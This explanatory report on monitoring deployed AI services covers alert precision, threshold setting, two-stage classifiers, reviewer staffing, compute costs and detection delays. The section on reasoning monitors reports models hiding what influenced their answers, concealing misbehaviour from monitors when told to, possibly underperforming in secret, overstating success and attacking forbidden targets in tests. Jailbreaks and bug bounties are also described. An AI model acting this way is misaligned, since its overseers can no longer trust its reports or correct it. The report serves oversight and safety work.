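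Bug bounties and threat intelligence rely on people outside the company and don't need usage data. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes both. The company offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that works across most questions in a forbidden field. It also paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Anthropic's search for suspicious spikes in account activity, however, depends on knowing what normal activity looks like, so it would be unreliable in a new product's first weeks.

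### Why most alerts about a rare failure are false

The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that a monitor wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real cases. If p is the failure's base rate, d the share of failures that the monitor detects and f its false positive rate, then:

precision = dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

The example service has 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 contains the failure. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of failures and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 95 of the day's 100 failures, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations. Its precision is 95 / 10,095, or 0.94%, so more than 99 of every 100 alerts are false.

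As with the graders used before launch, mistakes on harmless conversations far outnumber the real cases unless the error rate is extremely low:

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision, with 95 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate must be about as low as the failure's base rate. Better detection hardly helps, since catching all 100 failures would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

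Precision depends just as much on the base rate. The same monitor would have a precision of about 49% for a failure that occurred in 1 in 1,000 conversations. So a developer that doesn't know the base rate before launch cannot know the precision, even if it has measured the monitor's two error rates perfectly.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that a newer system refused 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier one. If these rates applied to conversations on the example service, the newer system would refuse 5,000 a day and the earlier one 38,000. Some of those refusals would be correct, so the false positive rate could be lower than the refusal rate. It could not be noticeably higher, because nearly all traffic is harmless.

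### Checking in two stages

A developer can reduce false alarms by giving suspicious conversations a second check. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that read both sides of a conversation. It more than halved successful jailbreaks in tests with human attackers but raised compute use by 50%. Anthropic then added a first stage, a classifier that used less compute, and ran the original classifier only on what this stage flagged. A false alarm at the first stage now used some extra compute instead of causing a refusal, so Anthropic could set that stage to flag much more.

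According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, a summary of the research, about 5.5% of exchanges go on to the second stage. The first stage in this version is a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Running it takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed those activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the complete system used one-fortieth of the compute of the classifier that was run on every exchange.

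Suppose the first stage on the example service flags 99 of the 100 failures and 5.5% of harmless conversations, which is 550,000 a day. Of the conversations passed to it, the second stage then flags 96% of the failures and 0.2% of the harmless ones. This produces 95 real cases and 1,100 false alerts, a precision of about 8%.

The developer has to measure the 0.2% on conversations that the first stage passes on to the second. These resemble the failure more than ordinary conversations do, so the second stage will make more mistakes on them than on a random sample. The second stage can't catch a failure that the first one missed.

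### Setting a threshold before launch

Most monitors give each conversation a score, and the threshold is the score above which they flag it. A lower threshold flags more failures but also more harmless conversations. A developer choosing a threshold needs harmful examples to estimate the detection rate and harmless traffic to estimate the false positive rate.

Real examples of a rare failure are scarce before launch, so developers write or generate synthetic ones. If a monitor flags 190 of 200 synthetic cases, the estimated detection rate is 95%, but chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from 91% to 97%. The synthetic cases may also differ from real ones, which is a larger source of uncertainty. Before launching its 2025 safeguards, Anthropic found that its classifiers blocked 100% of the questions from its own biological weapons trial, 72.3% of a public virology test and 64.6% of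 a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge. It did not expect to block everything in the public tests, because they leave out the most dangerous questions. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the test used to measure it.

OpenAI tests its misuse monitor for biological and cyber threats on borderline or high-risk cases from production traffic, examples from its investigators, and synthetic versions of behaviour it has not yet seen in real use. Bug bounties are another source of test cases. Anthropic planned to run its offline monitors on bounty participants' attempts. Because it would know that the participants were trying to get past the safeguards, it could check whether the monitors detected the attempts.

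The developer can estimate the false positive rate from earlier traffic. Suppose it runs the monitor on 1 million conversations with the previous model and wants a false positive rate of 0.01%. The threshold is then roughly the 100th-highest score. If the old model had the same failure rate, about 10 of those conversations would contain real failures, most of them among the highest scores. A person should therefore read the top 100 or so and remove the real failures before the developer sets the threshold.

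A developer with no earlier product can set thresholds using its employees' conversations or public ones, but those thresholds may be badly wrong if its customers' conversations are different. In one of Anthropic's tests, a classifier had a false positive rate of 17.9% on advanced biology questions. Few people ask such questions in ordinary chat, but a company selling the same model to laboratories would need a different threshold or a special arrangement for those customers.

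The right threshold also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a missed failure does L units of damage, a false alarm costs C, and q is the chance that a conversation with a given score is a real case. Flagging it is worthwhile if:

qL > (1 − q)C, or q > C / (C + L)

If missing a case is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag any conversation with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a real case. Precision below 1% may then be acceptable. But false alarms become much more harmful once there are more alerts than people can read, because real cases have to wait in the queue. The number of reviewers therefore limits how low the threshold can go.

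Different thresholds can trigger different responses. In the simulation of GPT-6 Astra on internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor gave 13.62% of the 54,218 tasks a severity grade of 1 or 2, mostly for faults such as overstating success, and gave 34 tasks a grade of 3 or higher. Alerting a person to every flagged task would have produced about 7,400 alerts, compared with 34 if alerts were limited to grades of 3 or higher. Developers can still track the lower grades as statistics, which might show a gradual change.

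Grade 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, its monitor has only given this grade by mistake or in synthetic tests. The grade's precision in real use is therefore zero so far, but this is no reason to turn the monitor off. The developer can't measure how well the monitor detects real cases until one occurs, so it has to keep testing the monitor with synthetic cases.

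### Running silently before enforcement

In silent running, a monitor scores live conversations and records what it would have flagged, but doesn't block anything or alert anyone. The developer reads some of the flags before turning on enforcement.

The monitor in the example should flag about 10,000 conversations on its first day. If staff read a random 500 of them, they should find about five real cases. If the monitor instead flags 60,000, the live traffic must differ from the test data. Perhaps many users write in a language the developer did not test, or a software fault cuts off the end of each message. Running the monitor silently at first lets staff find such mistakes before it locks out thousands of people.

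Meanwhile, harmful replies still reach users. This may be acceptable for a week with a new spam filter, but not with a classifier for weapons instructions. For severe harms, it is safer to enforce one threshold from the first minute and record what other thresholds would have blocked. The developer can raise the enforced threshold later if the records show that a higher one would have blocked fewer harmless conversations without missing more real cases.

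When developers update an existing product, they can do most of the silent running before launch. They connect the new monitor to the old model's live traffic, which tests the software and shows how the monitor handles ordinary users, but not how it handles the new model's replies. Internal deployment can help with that, and OpenAI based its live monitor for customers' use of Astra on the one it was already running on its employees' work.

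### Finding the cases that a monitor missed

Reviewers who read only alerts can find false alarms but not missed failures. The example monitor misses 5 failures a day among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations, or about 1 in 2 million. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 6 million random unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure.

Random samples of conversations are still worth reading after launch because they can reveal common problems that no monitor is designed to detect. A sample of 3,000 conversations would probably include at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000.

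To find rarer cases, the developer can concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations each day contain 3 of the 5 missed failures. A failure is then about 120 times as common among them as among unflagged conversations generally. People still couldn't read them all, but a larger offline model could check them and pass on a few hundred. Some of the sample should remain fully random, because a monitor may give a very low score to a kind of failure it can't detect.

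User reports provide an independent check on the detection rate. If users of the example service report 5 failures a day, the developer has 100 reports after 20 days. A monitor with a 95% detection rate should already have flagged about 95 of those conversations. If it flagged only 60, its true detection rate is probably closer to 60%. The failures users report may be unusually obvious, so even this estimate could be too high. But staff only have to check 100 reports instead of reading millions of conversations.

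### Recalibrating after launch

The developer should set the threshold again once it has a week or two of real traffic, and after every significant change to the model, the users or the monitor. A change of model can make an old threshold meaningless. For example, OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers that read a model's internal activations separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models.

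Improving a monitor's detection can also increase its false alarms. When Anthropic tested a way to retrain a classifier on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on the advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Testing only on attacks would not have revealed this increase. Anthropic thought adding more harmless biology questions to the training data could probably correct it.

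Usage data soon give a precise estimate of a monitor's false positive rate, because users have millions of harmless conversations each day. Confirmed failures accumulate slowly, and the monitor could already find most of them. If the developer retrains it only on those, it gets better at recognising familiar failures but may still miss others. Confirmed cases from user reports, bug bounties and random samples are especially useful as training data because they can include failures the monitor missed.

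When the developer changes a threshold, it should run the old and new ones side by side for a few days, just as it should keep old graders running after building better ones.

### Anthropic's design in May 2025

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards used real-time classifiers to check both the user's messages and the model's replies, and these classifiers could stop a reply. Slower, more powerful classifiers then checked conversations offline for jailbreaks that had succeeded. Anthropic also used a bug bounty and outside intelligence to learn about jailbreaks that both sets of classifiers had missed.

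The offline part of this design relies on Anthropic's expectation that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. A check that finds a jailbreak a day later could then still interrupt the project. If a few answers were enough, the check would come too late, and Anthropic acknowledged that its protection against such threats was weaker. For the same reason, offline monitoring is a reasonable main defence against a spam campaign that lasts for weeks, but not against an agent that can delete a company's files in a second.

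The best evidence for the live classifiers came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. But Anthropic said the classifiers it deployed were different ones, which were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. These changes make classifiers cost less to run and annoy users less, but they also tend to reduce detection, so the deployed classifiers could be less robust than the challenge suggested.

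Anthropic did test the version it was preparing to release. That version blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. This is reassuring about known attacks, but it doesn't show how well the new classifier would block people who adapt their attacks to it. A developer that makes its classifier smaller or changes its threshold after a test with human attackers should repeat at least part of that test on the final version.

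### Monitors at the launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra in September 2026 also use several layers, with separate systems for misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model.

The misuse system covers biological, chemical and cyber threats. According to OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns one of these topics. If it does, a model trained to reason about safety rules classifies the reply's risk and blocks the reply if the risk is too high. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activations as it writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to continue. A false alarm from this classifier therefore causes a short delay rather than a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, the safety model performed about as well as the monitor for GPT-5.5.

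The other system looks for actions that the user did not intend, such as sending private data elsewhere or making destructive changes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the system covers all external use of Astra with tools and takes significant compute. It reads the reasoning, actions, inputs and outputs, and can pause or end a conversation. It runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but a harmful action can finish before the monitor reacts. OpenAI describes its thresholds as conservative and accepts that the monitor may still miss misbehaviour.

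Coverage depends on how customers connect to the model. Some API requests carry nothing that links them to earlier ones, so OpenAI can check each request and alert the customer, but it cannot follow the whole task or pause it automatically. A monitor that detects a pattern over ten steps in the company's own app could miss the same pattern in these requests.

### How reliable is a model's written reasoning?

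Reasoning monitors are valuable because an agent's actions alone may not show its intent. If an agent does badly on a task, its written reasoning might show whether it made an honest mistake or underperformed on purpose. This is harder with Astra, whose reasoning, as already mentioned, reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

To measure this, OpenAI had Astra perform tasks and then asked a second model, the monitor, questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. OpenAI already knew the correct answers, so it could grade the monitor's responses. It compared monitors that read only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or all of these.

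Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor read only the model's reasoning, and usually when it read everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor read only the model's actions, although OpenAI attributes some of that gain to flaws in the tests. Across both models, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those limited to actions, so written reasoning is still worth monitoring even though it has become less informative.

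Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, or sometimes none. The difference largely disappeared when Astra wrote longer reasoning, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, information about a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave other grounds for them. A monitor reading that reasoning would have found a plausible explanation and no sign of the real influence.

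The scores in these tests combine the detection rate with the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. The simplest version multiplies the two. The monitor in the example service would score 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.95 out of 1, even though more than 99% of its alerts are false. Developers can use such a score to compare how hard different models are to monitor, but not to estimate how many false alerts they will have to handle, because the score does not include the base rate.

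OpenAI also tested Astra by telling it to conceal misbehaviour. Astra succeeded more often than Sol, particularly against monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions did much better, and in one coding test a specialised monitor with the full record caught nearly every case. OpenAI's live system did less well in that test, sometimes failing to give a case the top priority that alerts the security team at once. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model deliberately and secretly underperformed in tests.

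The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release, found a possible reason to expect more of this. It measured the length of maths problem a model could solve without writing any reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the figure rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, but if the rise is real, Astra can do much more thinking that a reasoning monitor can't read. The institute also found that the summaries of reasoning available to outside users were missing for up to 80% of some long simulated cyber tasks, so a customer's monitor that relied on those summaries would have had little to read.

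OpenAI released Astra because it broke restrictions less often than Sol, and because most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring. Some of the evidence for better behaviour can be seen in the models' actions, without reading Astra's reasoning. In one test with especially difficult hacking tasks, Sol mounted substantial attacks on a forbidden target in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none, though evaluation awareness may have affected this result too.

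It makes sense for a developer planning a launch to detect destructive acts, such as deleting data or spending money, from the actions themselves. For every new model, it should remeasure a reasoning monitor's detection rate on synthetic cases of misbehaviour before treating a fall in alerts as an improvement. There may be no reliable monitor for subtle misbehaviour such as deliberate underperformance. As an alternative, OpenAI is studying monitors that read internal activations. It says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new evidence that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't specify the limit.

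## How many reviewers and how much computing power should be ready?

The number of reviewers that a service needs depends on how many alerts its monitors produce:

reviewers on duty = (conversations a day × alerts per conversation × minutes per review) / productive minutes per reviewer per day

Before launch, every term is a forecast, so the developer also needs to know what will happen if the result is too low.

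### From alerts to reviewers

The monitor in the example service flags about 10,095 conversations a day, of which 95 are real cases. At five minutes each, reading all the flagged conversations takes about 841 hours. A reviewer might have six productive hours a day after breaks, meetings and training, so the service needs about 140 reviewers on duty every day. If each reviewer works 220 days a year, the service has to employ about 230.

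Nearly all of that work goes on false alarms. Suppose the developer adds a second automated check that removes 95% of the false alerts but also discards 5% of the real cases. About 500 false alerts and 90 real cases remain each day, which nine reviewers can read. The developer then misses about five more real cases a day, in addition to the five that the monitor already misses. Catching each of those extra cases by hand would take about 167 hours of reading. That much reading may be justified for a failure that could kill someone, but probably not for spam.

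The developer should keep verifying that the second check loses only 5% of real cases. About 1 in 2,000 of the alerts it discards is real, so one person reading 72 discarded alerts a day would find a real case about once a month.

An average of five minutes per review can also be misleading. A false alert might take two minutes, while a real case takes an hour because someone has to look at the account's other conversations and decide what to do. On these figures, the service needs about 71 reviewers without the second check and 18 with it, instead of 140 and nine. The second check still helps, but it reduces staffing by a smaller factor because the reviews it removes are the quick ones. Timing both kinds of review on test cases before launch would show how much they differ.

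Agents take longer to review, and attendees at the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe singled out "lengthy agentic tasks" as a strain on resources. In OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra on internal coding tasks, about 1 task in 1,600 received a severity grade of 3 or higher. If the email agent in the earlier example triggered alerts at the same rate, it would produce about 188 a day under the central forecast of 300,000 daily tasks. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would require 16 reviewers. With the same alert rate, the low and high forecasts of daily users would require about 3 and 63 reviewers.

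### What developers publish about their review work

Anthropic reported 1.1 million account bans and 36,000 appeals for the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025), and 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). A year later, the six-month total was 11.4 million bans, more than 16 times as high (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

That is about 63,000 bans a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, Anthropic would need about 875 reviewers on duty for bans alone, so software probably makes most of the decisions. Appeals add work that a calculation based on alerts leaves out. In the two earlier periods, 3% and 5% of bans led to an appeal. At those rates, 11.4 million bans would lead to 2,000 to 3,200 appeals a day, which would require about 60 to 90 reviewers at ten minutes per appeal. The number may be much lower, because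 people who open accounts in bulk may not bother to appeal.

Anthropic overturned about 1 in 700 bans in each of the earlier periods. This figure misses some wrongful bans because some wrongly banned users never appeal.

OpenAI also publishes figures on output. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Neither these reports nor the bans show how many people did the work or how long each case took. When Anthropic described its safeguards team in 2025, it listed the kinds of specialists on the team but gave no headcount, review volume or cost.

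The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their content moderation, including their "human moderation resources", according to the cover letter to OpenAI's 2025 report. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) puts its figures in separate data templates. These filings are the most promising place to look for staffing numbers, although they may not count people who investigate an agent's own mistakes.

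### Queues and backlogs

Little's law connects the number of alerts waiting to how long each one waits. If L is the average number of unresolved alerts, λ the number that arrive per day and W the average time in days until someone resolves an alert, then:

L = λW

With the second check, the example service gets about 590 alerts a day. To resolve them in four hours on average, the developer should have about 98 unresolved alerts at any time. If staff see 1,770, the average time has risen to three days. These figures come from Little's law, which applies to long-run averages in a queue that is not steadily growing, whatever order staff handle the alerts in.

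Social networks publish some measurements that AI developers don't. Jodel's *July 2025* (2026), a transparency report covering six months on a small network in Saudi Arabia, records 675,077 user reports of discrimination and violence, with an average resolution time of 31 minutes. By Little's law, about 80 of these reports were open at any time. Jodel took action 475,876 times in this category, which suggests that user reports can be much more precise than automated alerts about a rare failure. The 31 minutes may include time in the queue, so the figure doesn't measure reviewer effort and shouldn't go into the staffing formula.

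Nine reviewers can read 648 alerts a day, about 10% more than normally arrive. If use is three times the forecast for three days and alerts rise in proportion, each day brings three normal days' worth of alerts and the reviewers clear 1.1. After three days, the backlog is 5.7 normal days' worth, or about 3,400 alerts. When use returns to normal, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only a tenth of a normal day's alerts each day, so clearing it takes 57 days.

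In general, if demand is m times the forecast for D days and spare capacity is a share s of normal work, the time to clear the backlog is D(m − 1 − s)/s days. More spare capacity helps twice, because the backlog starts smaller and then shrinks faster:

| Spare capacity | Reviewers on duty | Backlog after the surge | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3,400 alerts | 57 |
| 25% | 10 | 3,100 alerts | 21 |
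| 50% | 12 | 2,700 alerts | 9 |
| 100% | 16 | 1,800 alerts | 3 |

Three extra reviewers cut the recovery from eight weeks to nine days. Adding them is inexpensive for a small team, but a team of 140 would need more than 50 extra people to have the same margin.

A developer can also borrow staff. Six additional reviewers would clear the backlog of 3,400 alerts in a week if they already knew the work. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that training existing employees was difficult, so the developer should train reserve reviewers before launch.

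If reviewers read alerts in order of arrival, one that comes in at the end of the surge waits about five days, even if a child is in danger. Reading the most severe and highest-scoring alerts first shifts the delay to the cases least likely to be real. If the backlog is still too large, the developer can temporarily raise the monitor's threshold and store the conversations it no longer flags so that reviewers can check them later.

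### The computing cost of monitoring

Checking every conversation with a model as capable as the one that wrote the replies could double the cost of the service, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A two-stage system costs much less. If the first check costs c₁ per conversation, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is:

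c₁ + e × c₂

The figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++* fit this formula closely. In Anthropic's first two-stage design, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage made up 77% of it. Passing on fewer exchanges would have saved little. Anthropic replaced the first classifier with the linear probe described earlier, and total compute fell by a factor of eight.

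Anthropic estimates that its classifiers now add about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the original system. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how companies screen traffic, notes that the 1% refers to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. Because that was a large model, the same classifiers would add a higher percentage to a model that needs less compute. The classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that needs to watch for fraud, self-harm and cyberattacks should not assume that 1% will cover all its monitoring.

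Google DeepMind's system for detecting cyber misuse also starts with a probe. Kramár and colleagues report that sending about 8% of cases to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced fewer errors than using that model alone, though the error bars were wide. They estimate that such a combination costs roughly one-fiftieth as much as running Gemini on everything. By the formula above, sending 8% of cases would cut the cost only to about one-twelfth if those cases were of average length, so planners should not assume the larger saving.

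Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design, and none of the techniques did much to stop attackers who adapt. The study covered only users' inputs, not the model's replies.

There is no comparable public figure for agents. OpenAI's safety overview does not give the cost of monitoring Astra. The monitor follows whole tasks, so the cost could be well above 1%. Attendees at NIST's workshops warned that companies may avoid monitoring altogether if it costs too much.

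When monitoring runs also affects how much computing power to reserve. A real-time classifier needs enough for the busiest minute, or it delays replies. If peak traffic is twice the average, it needs twice the capacity that average traffic requires. An offline monitor can catch up at night, but then harm that occurs at noon may not get a response until morning.

### Checking everything cheaply or a sample thoroughly

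With a fixed budget, a developer can run a thorough monitor on a random sample of conversations, or use a check that needs little computing power to choose which conversations to run it on. Suppose the example service's budget covers running the thorough monitor on 550,000 conversations a day, or 5.5% of its traffic. A random sample of that size would contain five or six of the day's 100 failures on average. The check described earlier would pass 99 of the 100 failures to the thorough monitor, which would flag 95.

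Screening conversations with a low-compute check is clearly better for finding known failures. A random sample is better for measuring how common those failures are, because the check does not influence which conversations are in the sample. Random sampling is also still needed to find unforeseen harms.

A reasonable compromise is to use nine-tenths of the budget on suspicious conversations and one-tenth on random ones, which would be 55,000 random conversations a day. An unforeseen harm that affected 1 conversation in 1,000 would appear in the random sample about 55 times a day, but the example failure would appear only about once every two days. To keep the suspicious conversations within nine-tenths of the budget, the developer would have to make the lightweight check flag slightly fewer conversations and would miss a few more failures.

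### When the demand forecast is wrong

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, reports a large forecasting error by a company with years of usage data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter "on an annualized basis". Despite the headline, revenue and usage roughly tripled in the quarter, which would be 80-fold growth if it continued for a year. The plan implied growth by a factor of about 1.8 over the same three months, so demand ended the quarter at about 1.7 times the forecast.

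Underestimating use by a factor of 1.7, far less than the gap between 10 and 80, is enough to overwhelm a review team. If the team had 10% spare capacity and alerts grew with use, every day would add more than half a day's work to the backlog, and the team would never catch up. Amodei mentioned only "difficulties with compute", as quoted by VentureBeat, so there is no evidence that Anthropic's safety reviews fell behind.

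Anthropic had a reason not to prepare for the highest forecast. Data centres take one to two years to build or reserve. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying in February that if a company committed to a trillion dollars of computing power and its revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

This argument is weaker for monitoring. If monitoring is expected to take 1% of computing power, reserving three times that amount takes another 2%. Reviewers cost more, but a company can hire them in months and move them to other work if demand is low. It therefore makes sense to plan monitoring for higher demand than the service itself.

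Growth can bring legal work too. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe* reports that the feature's average monthly users in the EU rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million between two successive six-month periods. Services with 45 million users face stricter duties, including regular audits. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and Slaughter and May, a law firm, says it must comply by January 2027. A developer close to such a threshold may have only a few months to find staff for the extra work.

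### Limiting demand to what staff can supervise

A developer that can't add reviewers quickly can use the staffing formula in reverse to calculate how many tasks its present team can supervise. Suppose it has five trained reviewers for the email agent. At 30 minutes per alert, they can read 60 alerts a day. With 1 alert per 1,600 tasks, they can supervise 96,000 tasks a day, or 32,000 active users who each set three tasks.

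The number of people to invite depends on what share of them will use the agent each day. In the high scenario the share is 40%, so the developer should invite no more than 80,000 people at first. If only 10% use it daily, reviewers will be busy about a quarter of the time, and the developer can send more invitations. Planning for the high scenario wastes some capacity, but inviting people based on the central scenario could give the team four times as many alerts as it can read.

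A waiting list works the same way, except that people ask to join. Both limit the number of users but not how much each one uses the system. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI started its rollout of Astra with selected customers. A few large companies running agents all day could still produce more work for reviewers than thousands of individuals.

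Rate limits, which cap how much an account can do in a given period, deal with heavy use and also slow down some misuse. If the agent can send only 50 emails a day for each account, a spammer needs 100 accounts to send 5,000 a day. Some spammers may well open that many, so the developer also has to make it harder for one person to open many accounts.

Usage limits also restrict honest customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes complaints about increasingly strict limits on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before Anthropic rented a data centre with 220,000 processors from SpaceX's AI business. Anthropic then doubled the amount that subscribers on several plans could use in five hours. A developer that limits use because computing power is short has good reason to lift the limit as soon as new processors arrive. But if the limit doubles, customers who had been reaching the old one could produce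 up to twice as many alerts. The developer should therefore check the length of the review queue before raising a limit, and add reviewers first if the queue is already growing.

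## How quickly does each deployment setting reveal a failure?

The wait in the review queue is only part of the feedback delay, which is the time from when a failure first occurs until the developer knows about it and its cause. During that time, the failure has to leave a trace, a person or a monitor has to notice it, a report has to reach the developer, and engineers have to find the cause.

Suppose a company gives its accountants the email agent from the earlier example. On a Monday the agent deletes a folder of invoices, and its log records the deletion immediately. On Thursday an accountant notices that an invoice is missing and tells the company's IT staff, who contact the developer the following Tuesday. The developer's engineers take two more days to discover that the agent confuses archiving with deleting in one kind of mailbox. They find the cause ten days after the deletion, including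 three days before anyone noticed and another five before the developer heard about it.

There was no alert, so more reviewers would not have helped. A monitor that read the agent's tool calls could have saved almost eight days, but the engineers would still have needed time to find the cause, and longer without the log. Logs can also be incomplete for technical reasons. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they had difficulty logging systems that run across many machines.

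### The wait for a first detection

Four quantities determine how soon a developer is likely to catch a failure for the first time: the failure rate r, the number of conversations a day v, the share of conversations open to inspection s, and the chance d that the monitor catches a failure it inspects. On average, the developer catches r × v × s × d failures a day. If failures are independent and the rate is steady, the chance of catching none in T days is about e^(−rvsdT). This chance falls to 5% when:

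T = 3 / (r × v × s × d)

This is the rule of three again, with days of use instead of tests. The table shows the results for the example failure, which occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000.

| Conversations a day | Share inspected | Chance of catching a failure | Time for a 95% chance of one detection | Failures expected by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100% | 100% | 43 minutes | 3 |
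| 10 million | 5% | 95% | 15 hours | 63 |
| 2,000 (a business pilot) | 100% | 100% | 150 days | 3 |
| 2,000 (a business pilot) | 5% | 95% | 8.6 years | 63 |

The number of failures expected before detection is 3 / (s × d), so it does not depend on volume. In the fully inspected pilot, the developer waits five months because the failure rarely happens, so few people are harmed before it is detected. On the large service with 5% inspection, the developer detects the failure within a day, but 63 people may already have had a harmful conversation. Volume matters more after the first detection. If engineers need two days to find the cause, the large service produces another 200 failures, while the pilot probably produces none.

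Engineers often need more than one case to find a cause. If they need ten, the wait for a 95% chance of having them is about five times as long as the wait for one. That is just under four hours on the large service with full inspection and more than two years in the pilot. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise a real case when they see it, even though it may appear among thousands of false alerts.

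### The settings compared

| Setting | Who holds the data | Likely first signal | What can still be corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | The developer | A classifier's flag or a user's report | The model, for everyone at once |
| API | The developer has the requests, and the app's builder knows the users | A flag on a request, or unusual traffic from one customer | The model or the customer's access, but not what the app has already told people |
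| Internal deployment | The developer | A colleague's complaint or an action monitor | Nearly everything inside the company |
| Long-running agents | The developer, the customer and the connected services each hold a part | A blocked action, or damage that someone notices | Actions the agent has not yet taken, and some it has |
| Health and other regulated uses | Usually the hospital, bank or law firm | A professional's correction or a complaint | Records and decisions, if staff can find the affected ones |
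| Downloadable models | Whoever runs a copy | Outside research or news reports | Future versions only |
| Business accounts with no data retention | The customer, if anyone | A flag on a single request, or a complaint from the customer | Future requests, and past ones only with the customer's help |

These differences make it risky to compare settings by their incident counts. Lin and colleagues note that companies reporting self-driving crashes in the US have unequal access to crash information, and that several reports may describe the same crash. A company whose cars send back detailed data can therefore seem more accident-prone than one whose cars record little. Similarly, a developer might find 100 failures a day in its chat service and none in its business product only because it can read the chats.

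### Consumer chat and APIs

Developers usually discover failures fastest in consumer chat, because the volume is large and they keep the conversations. Anthropic already stored consumers' messages and Claude's replies before it introduced a retention rule for business customers in June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't offer its option to keep no data on consumer plans. Individuals have less privacy from the developer than large companies do, so the developer learns sooner when its model fails them.

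User reports are slower than a monitor that checks everything, but not by much at this volume. If users report one failure in twenty, the developer has a 95% chance of receiving a report within about 14 hours. Pop-up surveys during a chat are less reliable. One attendee at the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore them and only unhappy users to respond, so a developer can't tell from a rise in survey complaints how common a problem is.

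With an API, the developer sees requests but often does not know who sent them or what happened next. The app's builder knows more about both. Rao and colleagues quote the researchers behind a transparency index, who observe that developers don't know how people use their models unless the companies deploying them collect and share this information.

Suppose a failure occurs only in one tutoring app, because of how its builder worded the standing instructions. The app has 2,000 conversations a day and the model fails in 1 in 100 of them, so the developer's 10 million daily conversations include 20 failures. A developer that read 1,000 random conversations a day would need about four years for a 95% chance of seeing one. The builder would need only six days if it read 50 of its own conversations a day. In this case, making it easy for builders to report problems would help much more than enlarging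 the developer's random sample.

Fixing the problem also takes cooperation. The developer can block a customer or change the model, but a change might break other apps that builders tested on the old version. If the fault is in one app's instructions, that app's builder has to fix it.

### Internal deployment

When the developer's own staff use a model, the developer can usually read the full record, including the model's reasoning, and ask the person who set the task what they meant. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines, a colleague could say which ones it should have deleted. Reports of a failure don't have to go through another company's support desk, and engineers can switch off the model without breaking a contract.

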